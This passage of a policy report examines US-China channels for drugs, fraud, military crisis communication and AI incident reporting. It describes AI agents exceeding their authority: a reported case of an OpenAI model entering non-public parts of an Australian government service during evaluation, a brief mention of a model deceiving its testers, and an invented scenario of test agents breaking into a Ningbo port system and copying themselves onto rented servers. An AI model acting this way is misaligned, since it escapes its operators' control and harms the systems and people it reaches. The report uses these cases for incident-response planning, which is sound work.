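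The results were legal changes and arrests. *Partners needed in war against drugs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China put 46 new psychoactive substances under control after the first meeting. *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu's (2026) testimony to Congress, says that in September 2024 China began controlling seven more chemicals, including three used to make fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. That November, American prosecutors announced charges against a Chinese chemical company, Hubei Aoks, and said Chinese police had made arrests and dissolved the firm.

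The group then "rapidly disintegrated" in early 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs over fentanyl, according to the Reuters report in the Irish Examiner's *Trump tries old tactic with China on fentanyl*. At least one investigation that the two countries' drug police had opened together in 2024 outlasted the group and led to an arrest in Tianjin in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, US jointly crack transnational criminal case* (2026).

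Trump and Xi agreed on a new working group in October 2025, and Trump halved the fentanyl tariffs. China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America the next month. The US Supreme Court removed the tariff pressure in February 2026 by striking down the remaining fentanyl tariffs, but the cooperation continued. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) notes that China timed some of its later export controls to coincide with Trump and Xi's meetings, so the cooperation was still partly a gesture of diplomatic goodwill.

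Two drug groups are now active. One, led by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), met in Colorado Springs in February 2026 and included prosecutors, customs officers and the Chinese central bank (DEA's *U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration and the People’s Republic of China Hold Bilateral* (2026)). The DEA (2026) says a case first presented at a working group meeting that month had led to American charges by May.

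The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security run the other group, which began in January 2026. It helped with a case in which Chinese police arrested 21 people, seized 475 kilograms of synthetic cannabinoids and closed four production sites, according to the DEA's *Chinese Nationals Arrested in China as Homeland Security Task Force Works* (2026).

It is much harder to say whether the cooperation has saved lives. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell to about 37,400 in 2025, less than half their peak in 2022–23. Liu considers it plausible that Chinese controls disrupted the fentanyl supply, but thinks treatment, overdose medicine, changes in drug use and the Mexican cartels may also have mattered. Liu would judge China's enforcement by refused export licences, seizures, prosecutions and closed companies. These are a better test for a working group than the number of deaths, because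 its members can affect them directly.

Critics have reason to be impatient. Henrietta Levin, who worked on China in Biden's White House, told Reuters that Beijing had sold counternarcotics cooperation to Washington at least three times in a decade. Re-establishing a former group should not count as a result.

### Can the police handle criminal use of AI?

The FBI and the Chinese ministry already have a suitable working group. FBI Director Kash Patel told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that they have four, covering cyber fraud, drugs, fugitives and violent crimes against children. Chinese officers visit the United States one month and FBI agents go to China the next. In May 2026 the two agencies and the Dubai police raided a scam centre in Dubai, and the FBI reported 300 arrests and $300 million seized.

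Fraud gangs can use AI to write messages in a victim's language or imitate a relative's voice. The US-China fraud group could therefore take on AI-assisted scams without a new mandate. Investigators would still follow money, phones and suspects, but could also record which AI tools the gangs used and how. Over a year or two, those records might give both governments a better picture of criminal AI use than they have now.

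The drug model needs some changes. Both countries belong to UN drug treaties with common lists of controlled substances, but no similar treaties or lists exist for AI. Fraud and extortion are crimes in both countries, but Chinese law also punishes political speech. In 2023, American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake accounts to harass Chinese dissidents abroad. The group's rules should list the crimes it covers, so that the FBI can refuse a request about a critic of the Chinese government without a dispute over whether the rules allowed the request.

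Lists of banned items also go out of date. When China controls one chemical, traffickers look for a legal substitute. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution complained in War on the Rocks that the October 2025 deal left those substitutes out. A list of banned AI tools would go out of date even faster, since a criminal can modify an open model and rename it.

Drug officials have found partial answers that would transfer well to AI. In the synthetic cannabinoid case, Chinese police also seized chemicals that were not yet controlled, according to CCTV News' *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026). American chemists are trying to identify new production routes before traffickers adopt them, and Chinese authorities warn companies about legal chemicals that criminals might buy. Police could similarly send AI companies a short notice when they see a new method of fraud, without banning any particular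 model.

Trust is a harder problem, because in March 2025 the US Justice Department charged two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with directing hackers for hire. If the FBI explains to that ministry how an American company detected an intruder, it may be informing people who work with the intruder. Jeff Crocker, a former FBI supervisor, told Reuters that the visits were "great cover" for spies. Patel replied that the FBI vets its visitors and knows who is coming. Vetting doesn't control what visitors learn, so detection methods and unpublished flaws in AI systems should stay out of these meetings.

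### Which channel for which task

The table applies the five tests to the channels. The cyber column describes the 2015 dialogue as it worked under Obama, because no ministerial successor is active.

| Test | Science agreement | 2015 cyber dialogue | Current police groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Modest, through the science agencies | Strong, through ministers | Good: both presidents back the drug work |
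| Technical skill | Good on measurement, untried on AI safety | Good on intrusions | Good on criminal cases, unproven on AI models |
| Regular meetings | Yearly on paper | Twice a year | Monthly visits, by Patel's account |
| Insulation from other disputes | Moderate: it lapsed twice but returned | Weak: it soon lapsed after the handover | Uncertain: drug talks broke down in 2022 and 2025 |
| Legal freedom to act | Narrow, and the Wolf Amendment covers the US lead | Enough for requests about crimes | Enough for evidence in agreed types of case |
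| Suitable AI work | Published measurement methods | Cross-border attacks and stolen models | Fraud, extortion and other criminal use |

None of these three channels would be well suited to general talks on loss of control or the testing of frontier models. The police lack the expertise for such talks, and there is no political permission to hold them under the science agreement. Reviving the whole cyber dialogue would also revive its arguments about state hacking, but the AI Dialogue could adopt the cyber dialogue's practice of reviewing how each side had responded to the other's requests.

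The fraud group could start soonest. The FBI and the Chinese ministry could choose one AI-assisted scam with victims in both countries and work on it for six months. They would record how long each request for evidence took, how much money they froze and whether anyone was arrested. Both governments would then know whether requests were being answered before they gave the group anything more sensitive.

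## Placing AI in the military and nuclear channels

Only the armed forces can say what a navy's drones will do when they meet a foreign warship. Since their 1998 maritime agreement, the American and Chinese militaries have added other channels, most of which work tolerably in calm periods but badly in crises.

### Who meets, and how often

| Channel | Who takes part | How often | What it can carry |
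|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Naval and air officers | Twice a year | Rules for close encounters |
| Defence telephone link | Defence ministers and top commanders | On request | Urgent messages, notices of major activities |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Pentagon policy officials, Chinese generals | Yearly | General policy, plans for other contacts |
| Theatre-commander contacts | Heads of regional commands | Occasionally | Incidents in one region |
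| Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group | Pentagon China officials, Chinese colonels | Yearly in name | The design of crisis lines |

The maritime talks bring together people who operate ships and aircraft. *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2025) describes the November 2025 meeting, which officers from the US Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and Coast Guard attended, as a discussion "between operators". The 2026 meetings took place in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. At each meeting, the officers review the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, a non-binding text from 2014.

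The defence telephone link dates from February 2008, and the two militaries added video in 2015. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that they also use the link to notify each other of "major military activities" under a second understanding from 2014. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are broader. At the 19th round, in December 2025, a U.S. deputy assistant secretary met a major general from the Central Military Commission's office for international cooperation and asked for a wider range of military contacts (U.S. Department of War, *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*, 2025).

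Regional commanders matter for AI because their forces would be the first to encounter the other side's drones. General Yang Zhibin heads the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the area around Taiwan. Global Times reported that Yang led a delegation to a defence chiefs' conference in Canada in 2026 and held side meetings there, including with Americans.

The crisis communications group, founded in 2020, has the most relevant subject. It has not met every year, and its fourth meeting took place in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon principal director, led the American side and Wang Wei, a senior colonel, led the Chinese side, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

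The two countries have no regular nuclear channel. They held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Shenzhen declaration promises a three-way dialogue with Russia that is also meant to cover the spread of nuclear weapons, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names no officials to lead it. Both governments now use the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship, but this is not a promise of nuclear talks. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* interprets the phrase as referring to politics and economics as much as the military balance.

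### What happened in real crises

In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Although the two governments had announced a secure telephone link between their presidents a year earlier, Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, and China suspended military contacts.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. The 24 American crew members landed their damaged aircraft on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, yet the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer his call. The maritime agreement, then three years old, was little use in an emergency because it provides for scheduled meetings. It was more useful afterwards. A year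 later a Chinese rear admiral led a delegation to the annual meeting, and the Americans toured a Chinese naval ship, according to the Office of International Information Programs (2002).

The closest precedent for a future AI incident is from December 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. The Chinese crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone's return but ignored the request. Neither side seems to have used the defence telephone link.

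The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts, who had told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears.

American officials then failed twice to reach their Chinese counterparts. During Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, neither Milley nor Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could get through. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Austin called again. China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined the call, and the ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for it. American officials had thought the link was meant for exactly this kind of event.

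The maritime talks also stopped from December 2021 until April 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024). Seven months after they resumed, another Chinese defence minister refused to meet Austin (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). Naval officers still held their annual meeting that month, so a minister's refusal doesn't always stop lower-level contacts.

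This record may somewhat understate how well the lines work, because governments rarely publicise calls that calmed things down. Milley's call, for example, became widely known only through a book published the next year. Still, hotlines exist for sudden events like the collision and the balloon, and in both cases the Americans couldn't get a prompt answer.

### Two ideas of what a hotline is for

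American officials expect the other side to treat a hotline message as urgent and answer it quickly. Freeman and McFarland trace this expectation partly to the Cold War hotline with Moscow. In this view, a hotline is most valuable when relations are bad.

Chinese officials often worry that a hotline makes American patrols near China safer for the Americans and therefore more frequent. They would rather discuss the patrols and American policy on Taiwan, which they regard as the cause of the danger. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve, which they could lose by answering the hotline too soon.

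A Chinese officer who talks to a foreign government without instructions also risks an accusation of foreign influence, so nobody answers until the leadership has settled on a position, which can take days. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China can't be as open as the United States because it is militarily weaker. The two Cold War superpowers didn't have this problem because they were roughly equal.

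The seatbelt objection is serious when an American commander has deliberately sent an aircraft close to the Chinese coast. It is weaker when a drone has lost contact with its operator and drifted off course, because neither government chose the risk. The calls of 2020 and 2023 also suggest when China will answer. In 2020 it feared an American attack and wanted to hear that none was coming, whereas in 2023 it had little to gain from talking. China might therefore answer a call to say "our drone is malfunctioning and we did not order this", even though it would not answer a call to complain.

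A text-only hotline might also help. Christian Ruhl, a global risk specialist whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes one that would let a duty officer confirm receipt of a message without having to reply.

### What the September commitment adds

The September promise of a memorandum on military crisis communication partly repeats an earlier one. In November 2025, after talks with China's defence minister, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up direct military channels (AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). Freeman and McFarland called that announcement a ritual. The newer promise is a little stronger because it commits the militaries to signing a document, and outsiders can see whether they do.

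Progress has been slow. The crisis communications group discussed "additional channels" five weeks later, but neither government's summary mentioned a memorandum. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, blamed disagreements inside the American administration for the slow progress and said negotiators hoped for a deal before the Shenzhen summit. A Global Times review of recent military contacts, published the day after the summit, listed no signing. A visit to China by Hegseth would be an obvious occasion for one. Asked on 13 November about reports of such a visit, a Chinese defence spokesperson said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

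The militaries already have a telephone line, so another one would add little. The memorandum would be more useful if it specified who answers, how soon they confirm receipt and what they may say before their leaders have decided on a position. It should also mention uncrewed systems, since the officer on duty may not know whether a drone is approaching because it was ordered to or because it malfunctioned.

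### Where a person comes into the decision

Officials have so far described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI only in loose phrases such as "a human being involved". If a navy sends out an uncrewed boat armed with missiles, for example, a person could be involved at three points.

1. **Before the boat sails.** An officer decides where it may go, what it may attack and for how long. The boat might then fire days later in a situation the officer never imagined.
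2. **When the software picks a target.** An officer on shore approves or refuses the attack. That could mean studying the sensor data and checking a second source, or pressing a button because the screen is flashing.
3. **After the missile is launched.** An officer can still call it off, provided that someone is watching and the radio link holds.

All three count as involvement, and the two governments have leaned towards different ones. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander could argue that this requirement was met before the boat sailed. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, China said it wanted to prohibit weapons that, among other things, work without any human control throughout and can't be stopped once started. A boat with a working off switch wouldn't fit that description. Both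 governments could therefore sign a statement about human involvement without changing their arsenals.

An agreed definition would have to be more exact. It could require that a named officer approve each attack, see evidence other than the software's recommendation and have enough time to refuse. Militaries will want exceptions, above all for defences against incoming missiles, where a person may have only a few seconds to decide. Listing those exceptions would be better than stretching the definition to cover them.

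The 2024 Lima statement covers only the last step of a nuclear decision, the leader's order. A leader who has ten minutes to respond to a false warning is formally in control but depends heavily on whatever produced the warning. The most useful addition to the statement would be a promise that a person will check any warning of attack against a second source that doesn't rely on the same software.

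### Why neither side can check

Human control of a weapon depends on software settings, training and habits. A software update can let an uncrewed boat that used to wait for permission fire by itself, and a satellite photograph would not show the change. Logs would show who approved what, but they would also reveal how the weapon finds its targets, and the side that hands them over could edit them first. An invited observer could watch operators follow the procedure but could not tell whether they follow it at other times.

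Chinese secrecy adds to the problem. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, cited by Freeman and McFarland, argues that Beijing puts building its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others, and relies on a high level of secrecy. The Pentagon is also unlikely to give Chinese officers access to its targeting software.

A promise that nobody can check may still have some value. Most commanders don't want weapons they can't control, so each side has its own reasons to keep the promise, and a public rule gives officers an argument against a supplier who offers to remove human approval. The promise becomes harder to keep when automation helps win battles. If one navy believes the other has secretly let its boats fire without human approval, it will be tempted to do the same, and no inspection could show that its suspicion was wrong.

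### Rules for drones and notices of tests

It is much easier to check what a drone does in the open. Crews can see how close it came, whether it showed lights and whether anybody answered the radio, and they often film the encounter. Adding uncrewed vessels and aircraft to the encounter rules is therefore the most promising of the military measures. A first version could cover four points:

- a minimum distance from crewed ships and aircraft
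- a radio frequency on which a human operator answers
- what the drone does if it loses contact with that operator, such as stopping or turning away
- how to return a drone that the other side has picked up

The last point comes from the 2016 seizure. China may object that such rules accept American drones near its coast as normal. Drafters might answer that objection by adding a sentence stating that the rules concern safety and don't recognise anyone's right to be in a given place. The officers in Shanghai have already agreed on topics for 2027 but haven't published them. If drones aren't on the list, either side could still ask to add them.

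The United States and China could build on their 2014 understanding about major military activities by notifying each other of tests, without having to announce laboratory work. A navy that planned to release 200 drones in international waters could give the other side the location, dates and a contact, so that nobody mistook the exercise for an attack. China took a similar step in September 2024, when it told Washington in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. A notice reveals that a programme exists, but foreign forces would probably detect 200 drones anyway. The two sides could start with exercises for which they already warn civilian shipping.

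### How the channels do on the five tests

| Test | Maritime agreement | Crisis communications group | Three-power nuclear dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to leaders | Weak: officers report up a long chain | Moderate: it works on a promise from the presidents | Strong on paper |
| Technical skill | Good on ships and aircraft, untried on AI | Policy officials, no known AI specialists | Unknown |
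| Regular meetings | Twice a year | Four meetings since 2020 | None yet |
| Insulation from other disputes | Weak: a gap of more than two years from 2021 | Weak, judging by past crises | Unproven, and exposed to disputes with Russia |
| Legal freedom to act | Enough for rules on conduct | Enough for contact procedures | Narrow |

Legal limits are tighter in these channels than in the trade talks. A 1999 US law bars the Pentagon from exchanges with the Chinese military that would create a security risk by exposing certain subjects, including nuclear operations, surveillance and other advanced capabilities. For example, American officers can discuss how far a drone should stay from a frigate, but they would need careful legal advice before explaining how the drone recognises the frigate.

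The maritime talks are the right place for drone rules, and the crisis communications group could handle notices. A definition of human control belongs in the yearly policy talks because generals and senior civilians attend them. For nuclear warnings, the United States and China would do better to extend the Lima statement between themselves before pursuing a three-way dialogue, which would also need Russia's agreement.

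### Should military and civilian AI talks be joined?

The main argument for keeping military and civilian AI talks separate is that China tends to cut off military contacts to show displeasure. If the same meeting covered drones and the testing of commercial models, an arms sale to Taiwan could end both discussions. Civilian testers would also find it harder to speak freely with Chinese officers in the room, and American companies might stay away.

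Those who want to combine them can point out that armies and businesses use some of the same models. A flaw that testers find in a commercial chatbot may matter to an intelligence analyst the same week, as the false report about the Chinese cargo ship suggests. In the first hours of an incident, nobody may know whether a runaway system belongs to a company or an army. NCAFP's *US China Report 2026* (2026) says that a conference of American and Chinese experts combined AI safety, governance and crisis prevention in a single recommendation. It also warns that limited official contact could let a dispute escalate out of control.

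The civilian and military talks overlap, but they don't require joint meetings. Each government can compare the results at home and tell its own military officers about any flaw discovered. Meeting separately loses little, and the civilian talks would have a better chance of continuing when the military ones stop. But in a fast-moving incident of unclear origin, the offices that answer the civilian and military lines in each capital need a way to reach each other at any hour.

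## Building a channel for AI incidents

The only public description of the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is one sentence in each government's list of results. Before anyone can use the channel, officials have to settle which events count, who may send a message, which office receives it and how soon an answer is due. They also have to decide how to authenticate and translate messages, what a sender may withhold, and how to test the channel.

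In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the September arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and evaluates them as confidence-building measures. Neither government can make the other send a warning, so officials must want to follow the rules in an emergency. Earlier governments faced the same problem with nuclear weapons, reactors and hacking.

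### Which events count

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union listed the events that each would immediately report to the other. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes the fear behind the list that a malfunction, a human error or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war. According to PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work on disarmament, the list covered unidentified objects on early warning systems and any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation. The word "unexplained" is useful because it lets an officer report an event before anyone knows the cause.

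Governments adopted the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents in response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms. The convention, adopted five months later, requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released, or may release, radiation that could affect safety in another country. The United States and China are both parties to it.

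The American proposal to report incidents that could affect national security is too vague for AI, because each government decides alone what threatens its security. Elmgren and Koh offer a better definition in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow deterioration. It also excludes attacks clearly made by a state, which they would handle elsewhere.

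Even this definition might miss events the other government would want to know about. In June 2026, according to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, so nobody's life or property seems to have been in danger. But a Chinese ministry that found an American model in its servers would be unlikely to accept that as a reason for the US not to have reported it.

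A list of things that people can observe would be harder to argue about. It could have four entries:

- an AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, or probably will, and the developer can't show that it has stopped
- somebody has stolen a frontier model and could use it for attacks in either country
- an AI system has caused physical damage, or nearly did, in a way that the other side could mistake for an attack
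- a developer has found a dangerous flaw in a model that organisations in the other country already run

The two sides would have to write the list together. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, cited in *China US Launch AI Dialogue*, favours reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US".

### Useful warnings and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more of the serious events but also produces more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies report 210 worrying events a year to the two governments, and that 10 of them threaten the other country. With a high threshold, officials pass on 5 of the 10 serious events and 4 of the 200 harmless ones. With a low threshold, they pass on 9 of the serious events and 40 of the harmless ones.

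| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Useful warnings | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 |
| False alarms | 200 × 0.02 = 4 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 |
| All messages | 9 | 49 |
| Share that are useful | 56% | 18% |

The loose rule produces four more useful warnings and 36 more false alarms, or nine false alarms for each extra warning. It is worth having if missing a serious event does more harm than nine false alarms. The harm from false alarms can go beyond a few officials' lost sleep. An officer who has seen four false alarms for every real warning will probably react more slowly to the next message, and politicians could read out the 40 false alarms as a list of the other country's failures.

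Sending messages at two levels would solve most of this problem. Officials would send an urgent alert for events that meet the strict rule, and a routine notice, to be read in working hours, for everything else that meets the loose rule. The other side would then learn of four serious events late rather than not at all. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers, borrowing a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

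### Who may send, and who picks up

The 1963 US-Soviet hotline had a problem with the final step of getting messages to the leader. Each government was responsible for delivering messages promptly to its own leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. On 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message to President Johnson. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled his surprise at learning that the American end of the line was in the Pentagon, and said he had it extended to the White House.

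The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for an AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in the September 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, to reduce the risk of war through "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". A State Department official directs the American centre, and the deputy is a serving military officer. Duty officers staff the centres day and night. They send, receive and translate messages and take them to whoever needs them, but they do not negotiate.

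The centres also exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, between 2011 and early 2023, or about six a day. Most reported routine events, such as the move of a missile from one base to another. The officers used fixed formats, so every notice of a missile launch gave the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the treaty notices but continued, under a 1988 agreement, to announce launches of long-range missiles.

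In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended this arrangement to hacking. They agreed that the two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious software, the risk reduction centres would carry formal messages and questions about incidents, and a telephone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The design was sensible because technicians, duty officers and senior officials could each talk to their counterparts.

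Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that no single office in either capital is responsible for AI and that Beijing still lacks an empowered evaluator of frontier risks. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with China's Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department already handles AI, so the choice of Chinese agencies has some logic.

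The first point of contact should be an office that is already staffed around the clock. In Washington, that could be the State Department's risk reduction centre, with an AI model tester on call. In Beijing, it could be CNCERT, the national computer emergency team under the Cyberspace Administration, which takes reports 24 hours a day. The Treasury and He Lifeng's office would get copies of any messages. The two governments could exchange these contacts by letter, as their financial regulators did in 2024, before they agree on anything else.

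The duty officer should be able to send the first message without a minister's approval. American officials might resist this, since a badly worded notice could embarrass the president. The problem is greater for Chinese officers, who usually wait for the leadership to settle on a position. The leaders could solve part of this problem by approving a blank form in advance, so that an officer who fills in only what happened, where and when is following an order.

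### Proving that a message is genuine

Before the hotline, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, depended on a telegraph messenger. He recalled that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The hotline that replaced the messenger was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected them, with a radio circuit as a backup. Written messages gave each side time to think and a record of the exact words.

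The designers had to protect these messages without revealing their own military codes. They used machines from a Norwegian company, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2024). Each machine combined the message with a paper tape of random characters, and the operators used each tape only once. Under the 1963 terms published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies to the other. If a message decoded into readable text, it had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape.

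Encryption is much easier today, but impersonation is still a problem. AI can copy a minister's voice well enough to fool a tired official, so nobody should act on an urgent warning made by ordinary telephone. The channel should carry text between two fixed terminals whose encryption keys the governments have exchanged in person. If a message looks odd, the receiving officer can ask the other country's embassy to confirm the message's number.

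On the hotline, each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. This kept the sender's exact words, but translators had to work under pressure. With a form, the two sides can translate the headings and standard answers months before an incident, though they would need to be especially careful with safety terms. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that one government may take words such as "controllable" to mean protecting users, while the other takes them to mean protecting national technology from foreigners. "The system kept running after its operators told it to stop" is harder to misunderstand than "loss of control".

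### When an answer is due

The Obama administration used the cyber arrangement on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. It sent Moscow a message through the risk reduction centres about malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and warned that interference would be unacceptable. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day. It replied through the same channel only after the election, denying the accusation.

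The line worked technically, and the Americans could be sure that the Russian government had seen the warning, which may have been all they expected. But they had used a channel meant for clearing up incidents to make an accusation, and accusations invite denials. Elmgren and Koh would keep attribution out of the AI channel altogether. Governments can still accuse each other through their embassies.

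The 2016 exchange also shows why confirming receipt and giving an answer need separate deadlines. A duty officer can confirm receipt within 15 minutes without taking any position. A reasonable deadline for a first answer to an urgent alert would be four hours, even if the answer is only that technicians are investigating. The sender could give an update every six hours until both sides agree to close the case. The existing defence telephone link is too slow for this because a call requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh.

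### What the sender may keep back

Under the 1986 convention, a government must report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident, its "assumed or established" cause, and what a neighbour needs to protect people, such as weather data and radiation readings. It doesn't have to disclose the reactor's design, and it can mark information as confidential. It must add to its first notice as it learns more.

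An AI warning can reveal more than a radiation reading. A country can describe a cloud of caesium without exposing a weakness, but a description of how an AI agent broke into a bank also shows the reader how to do it, and may reveal that the model is better at hacking than anyone had admitted. The sender could therefore withhold the model's design, its internal test scores and the company's name. The message should always include the addresses the agent is using and the systems it has entered, because the victim needs them immediately.

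Details of the software flaw that let the agent in are the hardest to share. The other country needs them to protect its own systems, but its intelligence services could also use them to attack systems that haven't been fixed. A workable rule would be to share the name of the affected program and a temporary workaround immediately, and the full details once the developer has released a patch.

### Companies know first

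Radar operators and power station inspectors work for governments or report to them directly, but the first person to notice an escaped AI agent is likely to be an engineer at the private company running it or at the company it has broken into. The engineer may not know for days whether the cause was a badly built test environment, an outside hacker or the model itself. The company's lawyers may want to know the cause before anyone calls the government, especially if the government might pass the news to Beijing.

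American law does not solve this. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) notes that California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including model theft and loss of control, and that New York requires reports within about 72 hours. California normally gives companies 15 days to report to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legal definitions focus on physical harm and catastrophic risk, so an incident in which an agent entered a foreign company's files without authorization might not qualify. Companies' arrangements with the federal testing centre are voluntary.

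China's rules require faster reporting but cover a different problem. Since November 2025, operators of ordinary networks have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These rules would cover a break-in by an AI agent if it did enough damage, but they might not cover a model that deceived its testers inside a Chinese laboratory. Elmgren and Koh mention, however, that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

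The federal testing centre could close part of the American gap without a new law by adding one sentence to its agreements with developers, requiring them to call a federal duty desk within an hour of learning that one of their systems had entered somebody else's computers. In return, the government would keep the company's name out of its messages abroad and would not treat the call as an admission of fault. The Cyberspace Administration could give Chinese developers a similar order.

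Sometimes the victim of an incident will notice it first, so the channel also has to carry questions, as the 2013 arrangement did. Asking "We see this activity coming from your country. Do you know what it is?" is a much better way to start than making a public accusation.

### An invented case

The company, the port incident and the messages in the following case are invented. On Tuesday 9 February 2027, Larkspur, a Californian developer, is testing a team of AI agents. Most offices in China are closed for the Spring Festival holiday.

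| Washington | Beijing | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 21:10 | Wed 10:10 | An engineer sees test agents contacting outside servers and stops the test |
| Tue 21:45 | Wed 10:45 | Logs show that an agent has entered the scheduling system of a container port in Ningbo |
| Tue 22:05 | Wed 11:05 | Larkspur calls the federal duty desk |
| Tue 22:50 | Wed 11:50 | The American duty officer sends an urgent alert |
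| Tue 22:58 | Wed 11:58 | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt |
| Tue 23:40 | Wed 12:40 | Beijing asks how the agent got in |
| Wed 01:10 | Wed 14:10 | Washington names the affected program and sends a temporary remedy |
| Wed 02:35 | Wed 15:35 | Beijing sends its first full answer |

The alert follows the agreed form:

An urgent alert about a hypothetical incident could read: "Urgent alert 2027-01. AI agents in a company's internal test entered outside computers without permission, starting at about 18:30 Washington time. The company noticed at 21:10. The agents entered the scheduling system of a container port in Ningbo and fourteen rented servers in two other countries. We have not confirmed that the incident has stopped. The company has ended the test, but copies may still be running on the rented servers. We do not know the cause. The company reports that the intrusion was not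 intended, and we are still checking with other US agencies. We suggest blocking the attached addresses and disconnecting the scheduling system from outside networks. For now, we are withholding the names of the company and the model, and the method of entry. We will send the next update by 04:50 Washington time."

Beijing replies that the port has disconnected the system and is moving containers by hand, that nobody is hurt, and that technicians have found the same activity at a second company. It asks the American company to keep its logs and reserves its position on who is responsible.

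The American officer was right not to write that the US government had nothing to do with the break-in, although Beijing most wanted to hear that. After 45 minutes, an officer can't know what every intelligence agency has been doing, and one false assurance could ruin the channel. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who proposed a military AI hotline in September, would let a government describe an event as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, according to Baptista and Chen. On the first night, a government will often be able to choose only the last of these honestly.

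The company took 55 of the 100 minutes between the engineer's discovery and the alert. A company that met with its lawyers first could easily have taken 12 hours. Beijing might then have discovered the agent on its own and spent the holiday deciding how to retaliate.

### If nobody answers

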